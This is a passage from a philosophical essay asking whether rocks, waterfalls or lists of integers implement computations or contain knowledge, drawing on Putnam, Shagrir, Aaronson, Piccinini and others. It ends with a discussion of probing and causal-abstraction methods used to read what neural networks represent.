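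A reader of Flint's essay on action suggested asking who *could* use the information. A parchment would contain knowledge of a coastline for a particular helmsman if the helmsman could steer by the coast's shape after looking only at the parchment. The sunken map counts again, because the helmsman could have used it if it had been moved onto the ship. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships count for less, since the helmsman would have to work out the shape of the coast before steering by it. The reader hadn't settled what to say about a helmsman who is sailing somewhere else and has no use for the map. Whether an object contains knowledge would also depend on how capable a helmsman we have in mind, since someone with good enough instruments and enough time could steer by the marks that light has left on a rock.

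## Can function, content or natural grouping pick out the right computation?

In the example of the rock with a clock, we grouped a marked rock at an even time with an unmarked rock at an odd time only because this made the groups follow the program we had chosen. Many philosophers would rule out such groupings directly. Others require more than a grouping, such as a purpose or a meaning.

### Grouping similar states

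The simplest restriction lets configurations share a group only if they are physically alike. Charge levels 7 and 8 in a memory cell are neighbors, so both can count as "high". The rock warming in the sun fails this test, because to make it go through A, B, A, B we had to group temperature T with T+2 but not with the closer T+1. The rock with a clock fails too, since a marked rock at time 0 is much more like a marked rock at time 1 than like an unmarked one.

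Without such a rule, even requiring particular physical inputs and outputs does little to rule out trivial implementations. In *Online Papers*, Peter Godfrey-Smith summarizes his 2009 argument that a functional description of the mind either applies trivially to any complex system or amounts to a description of behavior. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, explains the argument using a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5- and 10-cent coins. The machine needs one state for holding nothing, one for holding 5 cents and one for holding 10 cents. If it holds 10 cents and receives another 10, it dispenses a Coke and 5 cents in change, then returns to holding nothing.

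Now we replace the machine's insides with a bucket of water and drop the coins into it. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a new way. We group the state that follows a single 5-cent coin with the state that follows coins of 5, 10 and 5 cents, and label the group "5 cents". We group the states for every other sequence of coins, up to some length, in the same way. We then attach a device that detects the disturbance in the air and dispenses whatever the real machine would have dispensed. The bucket and device would give the right product for any of these sequences, including those nobody ever inserts.

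The detector is part of what Godfrey-Smith calls the transducer layer, the interface between a system and its surroundings, such as the retina in a human eye. People can lose their sight or get an artificial hand and keep their minds, so it is natural to think that the mind lies behind this layer, where the bucket has only water. This is a reply to the possible objection that the detector alone produces the bucket's behavior. Schiller quotes Godfrey-Smith as saying that a new transducer layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave just like an intelligent agent.

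Godfrey-Smith concludes that we need some limit on which physical states may be combined into one. Such a limit is a problem for functionalists, who want minds to be possible in many materials. Requiring the combined states to be physically similar also causes trouble for ordinary computers. Within the same second, one bit of a document may be a charge in memory, a magnetized spot on a disk and a pulse in a cable, and these have little in common except what the computer does with them.

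Schiller suggests that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system behaves. This test doesn't depend on how the states look. A real vending machine may be slightly warmer the second time it holds 5 cents, but swapping the warmer state for the cooler one makes no difference to its behavior. Swapping two states of the water, however, would produce ripples that nobody had prepared the detector for, so someone would have to adjust the detector.

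The swapping test excludes the bucket but apparently not Chalmers's input memory. If the tape records coins, swapping one "5 cents" tape for another leaves all the later labels correct, and a detector that worked out its response from the whole tape would need no adjustment. In a closed system without outputs, the test is the same as Flint's condition for a layer, which the rock with a clock meets.

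Neither similarity nor swapping excludes the cracked rock, because cracked rocks resemble one another about as much as charged memory cells do, and a rock stays cracked when one cracked configuration is swapped for another.

### One gate with two thresholds

Even if we group only similar states, we may have to choose between groupings. Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6 volts) or high (7 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

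| | Input 2 low | Input 2 medium | Input 2 high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 low | low | medium | medium |
| Input 1 medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Input 1 high | medium | medium | high |

If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If medium also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both interpretations group neighboring voltages and leave a gap between those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Both also give the right output for every pair of inputs, whether or not that pair ever occurs, so they satisfy Flint's condition for systems with inputs.

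The choice of threshold affects what the gate knows under Flint's definition. Suppose each input comes from a thermometer in a different room, with low for cold, medium for mild and high for hot. The three temperatures are equally likely, and the rooms vary independently. With the upper threshold, the output has about 0.50 bits of information about whether both rooms are hot, but only 0.02 bits about whether both are cold. With the lower threshold, the two figures are swapped.

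Shagrir also describes a second gate, whose output is low if both inputs are low, high if exactly one is high, and medium if both are high. If we send two high voltages to both gates, the first gives high and the second gives medium. With the upper threshold, we read this as 1 and 0, which is binary for 2, so the pair of gates adds 1 and 1 correctly. With the lower threshold, we read it as 1 and 1, and the device is a pair of OR gates. This result is much weaker than Putnam's, because the device does not implement everything. But it depends only on ordinary voltages, grouped the way engineers group them.

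Curtis-Trudel gives the even simpler case of a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, and OR if 5 volts stands for 0. No rule about groupings can settle which is right, because the groups are the same either way. This ambiguity doesn't matter to Flint, since mutual information doesn't depend on what we call the groups, although moving a threshold does matter because it changes the groups themselves.

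### Robust mappings

Anderson and Piccinini give a stricter rule in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. They require the exact physical state to carry neither more nor less information about the course of the computation than the computational state it maps onto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the warming rock. If we know only that the rock is in A, we can't tell whether this is the first or second A of the morning, but if we know that its temperature is T+2, we can tell that it is the second. The rock fails the rule because its temperature carries more information than the computational state. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the same rule against an argument modeled on Chalmers's.

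The rule's effect depends on whether the course of the computation includes its past. If only the future counts, the rule for a closed deterministic system is the same as Flint's condition, because any configuration in a group must then predict the later groups as well as the group does. The rock with a clock therefore passes. If the past counts too, the rule excludes most programs found in such a rock, because the marks and the clock together determine every earlier state of the program, and the program's present state usually doesn't. The rock that only flips between 0 and 1 may still pass, since its present group determines all the earlier ones.

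Including the past would also resolve the ambiguity in Shagrir's gate. On the AND reading, which uses the upper threshold, a low output voltage shows that both inputs were 0. An output of 0 doesn't show this, because one of the inputs could have been 1. The exact voltage therefore carries extra information, and the AND reading fails. The OR reading fails because a high output voltage shows that both inputs were 1, which an output of 1 doesn't. Only the description with three values remains. This fits Anderson and Piccinini's aim of removing the arbitrary groupings that make computation look indeterminate.

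But applied this strictly, the rule would also exclude the memory cell with ten charge levels. A sensor sets the cell to 8, and the charge then settles at 7. Both levels are high, but a charge of 7 shows that the cell was already high one step earlier, and a charge of 8 doesn't. We could avoid this by applying the rule only after the cell has settled, which is also when engineers read it. But a chip also gets warmer and more worn as it runs, so its exact state shows how long it has been running, much as the rock's temperature does. To exclude these changes, we would want to count only the charge. That seems reasonable for a memory cell, but someone then has to choose the relevant physical variables before applying the rule.

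A rock that cracked long ago seems to pass the test as easily as a memory cell that nobody is writing to. Anderson and Piccinini hold that their account rules out even the weak claim that every physical system computes something, so presumably they would not count mere storage as computation. Flint can't exclude mere storage from knowledge, because he wants his definition to include maps and genomes.

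### What the parts are for

The mechanistic account, which Piccinini developed before the robust mapping account, adds a requirement about function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system computes on this account only if it is a mechanism whose parts have functions and work together to process states according to rules that could apply in many materials. The parts of a rock have no functions, so a rock doesn't compute, however we group its states.

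The mechanistic account can explain mistakes. If a calculator prints 5 when someone enters 2 + 2, this account implies that it has malfunctioned, whereas a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function. This distinction could help define knowledge, because a sensor with crossed wires has as much mutual information with what it measures as a correctly wired one.

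It is hard to say where functions come from. In the discussion under *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini explains that they are contributions to the goals of organisms, and that a physical process can make such a contribution only if it is usable. A laptop's function therefore depends on people, but it may not depend on whoever is observing the laptop. Shagrir describes the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo's view that a laptop's designers and users determine its function, and an outside observer cannot choose it.

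In the two-room example, the gate's function could determine which threshold is correct. If someone installed the gate to turn on a fan when both rooms are hot, the upper threshold is correct. But we learn this from the gate's history or its connection to the fan, because the gate's voltages would be the same if someone had installed it to detect frost.

A test based on intended function would also fail to address one of Flint's main worries. If a robot vacuum cleaner built to clean floors learned to model human psychology, the test would overlook that model. One could answer that the robot's memory has the more general function of storing whatever its programs produce, which would include the model. This would work for a computer whose designers chose the bits, but the tester would then have to count everything in that memory, including video that no program will ever use.

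### Letting content decide

Shagrir argues that we should use content, meaning what a system's states represent, to pick out the right computation. His gate computes AND if low and medium voltages represent zero and high voltages represent one, but it computes OR if medium and high voltages both represent one. On this view, rocks don't compute because their states don't represent anything, although Shagrir allows that any physical system could compute something in the right circumstances. He credits Sprevak and the philosopher Michael Rescorla with versions of the same argument.

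Shagrir's argument starts from the fact that one physical system can implement several automata at once, and that we count different ones as its computation in different settings. He imagines moving a sensor from a visual system to an auditory one. The sensor works the same way physically, but its medium voltage now represents the same thing as its high voltage, whereas before it represented the same thing as its low voltage. He thinks we would then say that the sensor performs a different computation. Since the sensor's own physical properties haven't changed, they can't explain the difference, so he concludes that content must.

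On this view, the computation depends on which physical states share a content, so many changes of content don't affect it. If we decide that 0 and 1 stand for apples and oranges instead of numbers, the same voltages are still grouped together and the computation is the same.

One objection to using content is that a calculator responds to the voltages of its digits and would work the same way whatever the digits stood for. Shagrir agrees, but says that content can help classify a process without causing anything in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another objection, that computer scientists and mathematicians define computation without mentioning representation. This is a serious problem for a general theory of computation, but a less serious one for Flint, who only needs a way to choose among groupings.

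He thinks the larger problem is that whether the rock counts as computing depends on the theory of content. On one theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Light from the Earth leaves information on the orbiting rock, so the rock's marks would be representations, and changes among them could count as computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this reasoning as one source of the view that everything computes.

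### Reading the memory back

We can choose a threshold for Shagrir's gate without appealing to content. Suppose we connect its output to a relay that closes above 6.5 volts and starts the fan. Only a high output now starts the fan, so there is a physical reason to group low with medium. If we add another relay that closes above 3.5 volts and turns off a heater, there is also a physical reason to use the other threshold. The gate then computes both functions, and both affect what happens next.

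Dehghani makes a similar idea into a requirement. Besides well-separated groups and reliable transitions, an autonomous computer must have an internal readout y whose state selects the next physical operation:

x(n+1) = F_C(y(n))(x(n)).

Here C assigns an operation to each state of the readout, and F with that subscript is the operation the system performs. The readout must let an observer learn what is in memory and also change what the system does.

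The bouncing droplet's own waves steer it, so it responds to a record of its path. If experimenters shift the timing of the bounces by half a cycle, the waves push the droplet the opposite way. It then retraces its path for a while, and its new waves cancel the old ones. The system can therefore write, store, read and erase a record. But the experimenters decide when the erasing starts, so Dehghani does not class it as an autonomous computer. A wave detector could replace the experimenters by shifting the timing whenever the waves passed some threshold.

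This criterion seems to exclude the orbiting rock, because its faint marks don't select any operation. It also excludes a go-kart's data recorder, which never reads its own recordings. A genome could pass, because cells read their genes. Dehghani proposes the criterion as a test for computation, not knowledge. As a test for knowledge, it would exclude the sunken ship's map, because nobody reads the map.

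The equation is also easy to satisfy, because we can divide the state of almost any system into a part y and everything else, and describe y as selecting how everything else changes. Suppose the rock stands where rain freezes every night. If it is cracked, water gets in and the ice widens the crack, but if it is whole, the water runs off. Whether the rock is cracked therefore selects what happens next, and the two states differ enough that a little noise doesn't turn one into the other. Dehghani speaks of a dedicated readout subsystem, and the crack isn't dedicated to reading anything. But to say what makes a part dedicated to reading, we would probably have to say what the part is for, which brings back the question of where functions come from.

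### Does an observer have to choose?

Searle would say that these rules fail because they look in physics for something that observers assign. In 2026, Alexander Lerchner made a related argument about what he calls the "abstraction fallacy". Bishop and Nasuto (2026) explain in *From Maps to Metabolism* that this is the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as an intrinsic physical process. Lerchner calls computation "mapmaker-dependent", comparing it to a map that someone draws of a territory.

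Lerchner applies this to robots. Sensors turn heat, light and pressure into continuous voltages, and a converter that someone has calibrated turns the voltages into digital states. A program manipulates those states, and motors turn the results back into physical forces. He argues that connecting a program to the world doesn't make it conscious, because the program still handles only symbols that have lost their original physical character. He doesn't limit consciousness to living things, but thinks it would depend on a system's physical dynamics, not its program.

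Bishop and Nasuto argue that the mechanistic account doesn't solve this problem. Someone still has to decide where a system ends, which of its physical differences count as different states, and how to map those states to a computation. They say the physical facts don't settle these choices.

They are right that physics leaves room for choice, as Shagrir's gate shows. But once somebody has chosen a converter's threshold and built the converter, voltages on either side of the threshold affect the rest of the robot differently, whoever is watching. A tester who knew nothing about the designer could find the threshold by varying the voltage. Besides, Lerchner's conclusion is about consciousness. Even if he is right that running a program can't produce experience, the robot's memory could still contain information about the room that the robot uses to steer.

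Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account, rejects the sufficiency thesis, and sees no harm in a free choice of mapping. He values the account because it is minimal, and thinks people can still single out the machines they design as computers for practical purposes.

Curtis-Trudel gives a more detailed defense of this kind of tolerance, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If we hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask how many there are, the answer could be 52 cards or one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question normally makes clear what to count. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel says that a system implements a computation only relative to a labeling scheme. Once we fix the scheme, it is a real question whether the system implements a given program.

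This restores some explanations that the triviality arguments seemed to rule out. If a laptop implemented every sorting method, we couldn't explain its slowness by saying that it uses an inefficient one. Under the labels its engineers chose, it implements only the inefficient method, so that method can explain why it is slow.

Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, uses the same example of a pile of cards against Anderson and Piccinini, and doubts that we need a single test for which systems compute. Anderson and Piccinini reply that different counts of the cards all describe real ways of dividing up the pile, whereas the mappings in triviality arguments capture nothing about a system's physical structure. They compare the claim that everything computes everything to the claim that a block of marble is already every statue someone could carve from it. But they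 agree that even under their rules, one system can have several computational descriptions.

Curtis-Trudel's defense works better for computation than for Flint's problem. An engineer's goal can fix the labels on a circuit, but a tester who asks whether there is knowledge in the container has no such goal. If the tester adopts the labels "majority of the marks for" and "majority against", whether the rock has information about the lamp becomes a factual question, and the answer may well be yes. That answer isn't trivial, but it doesn't explain how the rock differs from the robot vacuum cleaner.

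### Where would the content come from?

If Flint accepted Shagrir's proposal and used content to choose the layer, a tester would have to know what the gate's output is about before applying the definition, and that is most of what the definition was supposed to reveal. To find out whether the gate knows that both rooms are cold, for example, the tester has to choose a threshold. The lower one is right if medium and high outputs both represent the fact that at least one room isn't cold, so the tester would need to know what those outputs represent before choosing it.

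Piccinini makes a similar objection to content-based theories of computation. Many philosophers hope to explain how mental states get their content by describing the brain's computations. If content determines which computations the brain performs, the explanation is circular. Shagrir replies that the theory can still succeed if it also explains content in terms that don't mention meaning or minds. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that appealing to computation makes such an explanation unnecessary.

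This is a good defense of a theory of computation, which can take its explanation of content from elsewhere. A definition of knowledge can't do this so easily, because the separate explanation of content would have to explain most of what the definition is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of view about what gives representations their content, and each raises a problem for Flint. If talk about content is only a useful way to predict and explain behavior, then knowledge based on content is no more objective than such talk. If content is real but irreducible, no definition in purely physical terms can include it. If content reduces to something physical, the simplest candidate is a reliable connection between a state and the world, and the marks on a rock can have such a connection too.

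Choosing the layer with the most information about the world doesn't avoid the problem, since that is always the finest layer. If we instead choose the coarsest layer that answers a particular question, the choice depends on the question. Asking whether both rooms are cold gives the lower threshold, and asking whether both are hot gives the upper one. The tester has to supply the questions, as researchers do when they test a language model with a list of questions, but Flint wanted a definition that would work before anyone had thought of the right question.

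Appealing to function is less clearly circular. Flint lets a definition explain what an agent is along the way, so he could accept an account of function that starts from physics, perhaps using survival as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do. But if we could already identify the parts of a system whose function is to keep track of the world, we could measure how well they do it without first finding a digital abstraction layer.

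## Is the work done by the system or by the mapping?

Someone who labels a rock so that it multiplies two numbers has to work out the product to write the labels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson builds a test on this observation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Computational complexity is the study of how the number of steps or the amount of memory a problem requires grows with its size.

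Aaronson's example is a waterfall. The laws of physics take each of its possible starting states to a different final state. We number some of the starting states from 1 to n and choose any rule that shuffles those numbers. If the rule sends 1 to 5, we label the final state that follows starting state 1 with "5", and we label the others the same way. The waterfall then follows the rule from all n starting states, not just from one as in Putnam's argument. The numbers could stand for chess positions and moves, so under some labeling the waterfall plays chess.

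Suppose we want to use the waterfall to play a real game of chess. We need a program that turns a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and turns the final state into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, some other program plays equally well, takes similar time and memory, and never uses it. If he is right, the program that does the translating also works out the moves.

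This is a conjecture, because a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. It also assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. If each final state were labeled with the right move, reading off the move would be easy, but someone would already have solved the chess problem to write the label. Aaronson notes that factoring a number would similarly be trivial if we wrote every number as a list of its prime factors.

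### Counting the steps

Let A(n) be the number of steps the best program takes on a problem of size n without the system. Let B(n) be the number of steps needed to enter the problem into the system and read out the answer, counting each use of the system as one step. The system does a substantial part of the work if B(n) grows much more slowly than A(n). If the two grow at about the same rate, the mapping does the work.

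We can try this on the earlier rock, which has a row of marks b and a clock t. Its states are grouped by g(b, t) = Pᵗ(b), where P is one step of a program. Suppose the marks record two n-digit numbers and P is one step of long multiplication, which takes about n² single-digit multiplications plus some additions.

| | Pocket calculator | Rock with marks and a clock | No device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
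| Entering the numbers | copy 2n digits | copy 2n digits | nothing |
| Getting the answer | copy up to 2n digits | n² multiplications | n² multiplications |
| Total for 3-digit numbers | 12 copies | 6 copies, 9 multiplications | 9 multiplications |
| Total for 100-digit numbers | 400 copies | 200 copies, 10,000 multiplications | 10,000 multiplications |

Using the rock takes slightly longer than running the program ourselves, because we have to run the program anyway to find out which group the rock is in. We could instead look up the rock's group in a table, but the table would need a million entries for pairs of three-digit numbers and 10²⁰⁰ for pairs of 100-digit numbers, and someone would have to fill them in.

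Aaronson adds that the translation has to be too weak to solve the problem alone. Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They wanted a problem to count as hardest if a program with access to its answers could solve all the others. But if that program can itself run for a reasonable time, it can solve the other problems without using the answers, so every problem counts as hardest. One standard remedy is to give the program very little memory. For the same reason, Aaronson thinks the claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's is empty unless a procedure too weak to perform either computation can translate between them.

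### A list of integers

David Manheim makes a related argument in his 2024 online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. He replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers and matches integer N to step N of any program we like.

Suppose the program multiplies 347 by 286, and we list the state that each integer from 1 to 10 stands for. The integer 1 stands for the two numbers on an empty page, 2 for the page after one step, and so on. The last entry must contain 99,242, so we have to do the multiplication to write it. This list satisfies the simple mapping account just as Putnam's rock does, yet hardly anyone would say that counting from 1 to 10 multiplies 347 by 286. Manheim concludes that the computation happens wherever someone constructs the mapping. For a real computer, by contrast, we can find a mapping that is simple relative to the program.

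Manheim also argues that matching every program to integers would require solving the halting problem, that is, deciding for any program whether it ever stops. This part of the argument doesn't seem to affect Putnam, who claims only that a rock implements an automaton for a chosen period. We can run any program for a million steps and list its states without knowing whether it would ever stop.

### Does the cost of the mapping matter?

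One reader of Manheim's essay objected that the mapping doesn't move the popcorn or the molecules in the wall, and that nobody has to write it down. If running a program is enough for consciousness, the reader argued, the popcorn should be conscious whether or not anyone has worked out the labels, since brains don't need anyone to label them either. Manheim answered that the rock's states do no work, whereas a brain's circuitry does, and that doing a calculation earlier doesn't move it into the rock.

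I think this objection is a reasonable one against using the test to settle questions about experience, because it isn't obvious why an experience should depend on how hard it is for someone else to decode. The objection matters less for knowledge in Flint's sense, which is connected with the capacity to act, because information that takes as much work to extract as to compute from scratch is little help to anyone acting on it.

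Another difficulty is that complexity theory describes families of problems that grow without limit, while a wall is a single object of fixed size. For three-digit numbers, the calculator takes 12 copies and the rock takes 6 copies and 9 multiplications, so which takes less work depends on how many copies we count a multiplication as. That choice stops mattering only for longer numbers. Aaronson discusses a similar problem about chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, the theory's usual standard for easy problems doesn't exclude it. He replies that such large constants are rare in practice, so growth rates usually explain which problems are hard.

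We also have to choose the family. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 has factors other than 1 and itself. People find this question hard for large numbers in general, but easy for those that end in 0. Similarly, nothing about a rock with marks on it determines which larger rocks and harder problems we should compare it with.

Even when the system does the computing, the mapping can be complex or hard to find. A computer that encrypts its memory is still computing, but its contents look like noise without the key. The mapping is easy to compute with the key but practically impossible to find without it, and Flint's tester starts without one. Ordinary computers pose a milder version of the problem. Virtual memory lets an operating system move a program's data between chips and disks, so the mapping has to track where the data is. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), by the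 philosopher Tyler Millhouse, discusses Joslin's argument that such features make the mappings for real computers very complex. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity.

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes ranking mappings by their simplicity. He first requires a mapping to get the counterfactuals right, then measures its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A short program can still take a long time to run. The million-entry multiplication table shrinks to a few lines if we replace it with the rule for multiplying, but following the rule still takes time. Millhouse therefore judges the mapping's length relative to the complexity of the abstract machine, so a mapping that contains the whole program scores poorly even if the program is short.

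This gives a ranking, and he considers adding a threshold for genuine implementation but doesn't endorse one. A reader of Manheim's essay suggested a ratio for comparing a sandstorm with a mind. We take the length of the shortest program that prints a record of the mind's activity when given a record of the sand, and divide it by the length of the shortest program that prints the same record without the sand. A ratio near 0 means the sand supplies nearly everything, and a ratio near 1 means almost nothing comes from the sand. We would still have to decide how to classify a ratio of 0.5. The reader also worried that someone must first choose a sensible way to encode the sand and the mind as 0s and 1s.

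Another reader thought Manheim had shown only that some interpretations are bad, which falls short of an objective account of computation. Manheim replied that he could point out something that isn't on fire without being able to define fire. That seems right to me, but Flint needs more than a way to reject bad cases. The rock that cracked when the lamp was on also passes the test. We can see the crack in one step, and without the rock, no amount of calculation would tell us whether the lamp had been on. Counting steps can show that a rock isn't multiplying, but not that it has no record of the world.

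### Requiring independent outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses growth to define knowledge itself. The definition divides the logarithm of the number N of independent outputs a system can produce by the length C of its complete description:

I = log N / C.

A system *knows* a domain, such as multiplication, if N grows without limit while C stays fixed. The school method of multiplying qualifies, because it works for numbers of any length and, by Choi's estimate, takes about 800 bits to describe. A multiplication table doesn't, because longer numbers need more entries.

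Two outputs are independent if having one barely shortens the shortest description of the other. Choi uses this condition against Putnam. If the rock's state at one moment determines its state at the next, the later output can be predicted from the earlier one, so relabeling the states doesn't create independent outputs. Choi adds that a wall doesn't give independent outputs for different inputs.

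The argument from prediction also excludes systems that do have knowledge. Choi proves that the successive outputs of a knowing system are predictable from one another, since each comes from the last by a short, fixed rule. A computer working through a multiplication is as predictable from step to step as Putnam's rock. So the condition has to rely on comparing different inputs.

That comparison excludes Putnam's original rock, whose mapping covers only one run, but not a machine that copies its inputs onto a tape. Different inputs leave unrelated tapes, the copying mechanism has a short description, and Choi doesn't count the tape in that description because working memory can be external. The machine therefore knows how to copy, which may be acceptable. But if we label each tape with the product of the numbers on it, as in Chalmers's construction, the labeled outputs are as independent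 as a calculator's. We can exclude this machine by counting the labeling rule in C or by asking who carries it out, but then we are relying on Aaronson's question rather than on independence.

Choi also accepts that a source of truly random outputs passes, and relies on correctness to set it aside. But correctness depends on a domain that someone specifies, and nobody has specified one for Flint's sealed container.

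### Probes that do the work themselves

Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem when they try to read what a network has stored. As a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict some fact from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun. They train the probe on some sentences with known answers and test it on others. If it does well, they may conclude that the network has represented the fact.

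A probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, in separate places, and we want to know whether it also represents the fact that they differ. A *linear probe*, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, cannot get all four combinations of a and b right. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can learn to compare the bits. Its success shows that the network stores a and b, but the comparison happened in the probe.

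Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to choose among 45 parts of speech. For a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training encouraged it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

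| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech, but much better at memorizing arbitrary tags. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which can help a probe memorize their tags.

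In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind this. They argued that if the aim is to measure the mutual information between activations and parts of speech, any probe gives a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They also saw no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since learning a language involves memorizing words.

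They inferred from this argument that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. If a network gives different activations to different sentences, we could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Since processing can't add information, the activations have exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. In their experiments on eleven languages, the activations of the language model BERT gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech than a simple list of word vectors in only five. For grammatical relations between words, the improvement was at most 12%. They concluded that researchers should define how *easily* a probe can extract information, but they didn't attempt a definition themselves.

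They named one possible exception to the lack of such a definition. A few months earlier, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had defined information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader may use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all methods f in V,

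where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true answer y after seeing x. The *usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a reader limited to fewer methods, processing can increase it. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information until someone decrypts it. In the two-bit example, a linear reader has zero bits of usable information about whether a and b differ. If the network compares them and stores the result, the same reader has one bit, although the mutual information is one bit both before and after the comparison.

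This helps with Flint's worry that his definition gives a machine no credit for understanding its recordings. If the reader can look up a stored hour but can't analyze 720 readings, the machine that worked out when the lamp comes on now scores higher than the one that only kept the readings. The same would be true of a robot vacuum cleaner that turned its recordings into a model of human psychology.

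Usable information still doesn't help with a fixed product such as 384,384 × 20,201, because the answer never varies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. Like usable information, this measure allows computation to create information. Both approaches require someone to choose the observer's limits.

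### Current practice

Linear probes remain common, though *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) observes that their success doesn't explain why networks make information available in such a simple form. Control tasks are also still used. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure.

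Researchers now often adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Earlier activations helped more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

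The control can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) read parts of speech from a language model by prompting it, and scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this was the least selective method in the study, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the scores of control probes barely changed as two language models were trained, so for many tasks selectivity rose and fell almost exactly as raw accuracy did. Subtracting the control there adds little information about when a model learns something beyond what the raw score provides.

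Even a selective linear probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) accepts that a deterministic model's activations contain nothing that isn't already in its input. It therefore asks how the model organizes the information and whether the model uses it, and it defines its target partly by comparison with what one could reconstruct from other sources. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write that the debate over how complex a probe may be "was never solved", and that it returns in these experiments as a debate over how complex an alignment map may be.

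## Can every neural network be matched to every algorithm?

Researchers can test a claim about the whole algorithm a network follows by changing the network's activations and watching its output. They look for a *causal abstraction*, a match between a detailed system and a simpler algorithm that still holds when someone changes parts of either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, introduces the idea with a small circuit.

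The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part checks whether the first two inputs are the same, another checks whether the last two are the same, and the output is "yes" if the two checks agree. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the last pair doesn't, so the output is "no". If we force the result of the second check to be "same", the output becomes "yes". Changing a part from outside in this way is called an *intervention*.

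Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a neural network for the same task, with weights chosen by hand. Each neuron in its first hidden layer subtracts one input from its neighbor and replaces a negative result with 0. The first two neurons are both 0 if the first two inputs are the same, and otherwise one of them is 1. The other two do the same for the last two inputs, and later neurons compare the pairs. This suggests that the first two neurons together correspond to the circuit's first check.

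We can test this with an *interchange intervention*, in which we run the network on two inputs and copy the values of the first two neurons from one run into the other.

| | Input | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Run 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Run 1 with two neurons from run 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |

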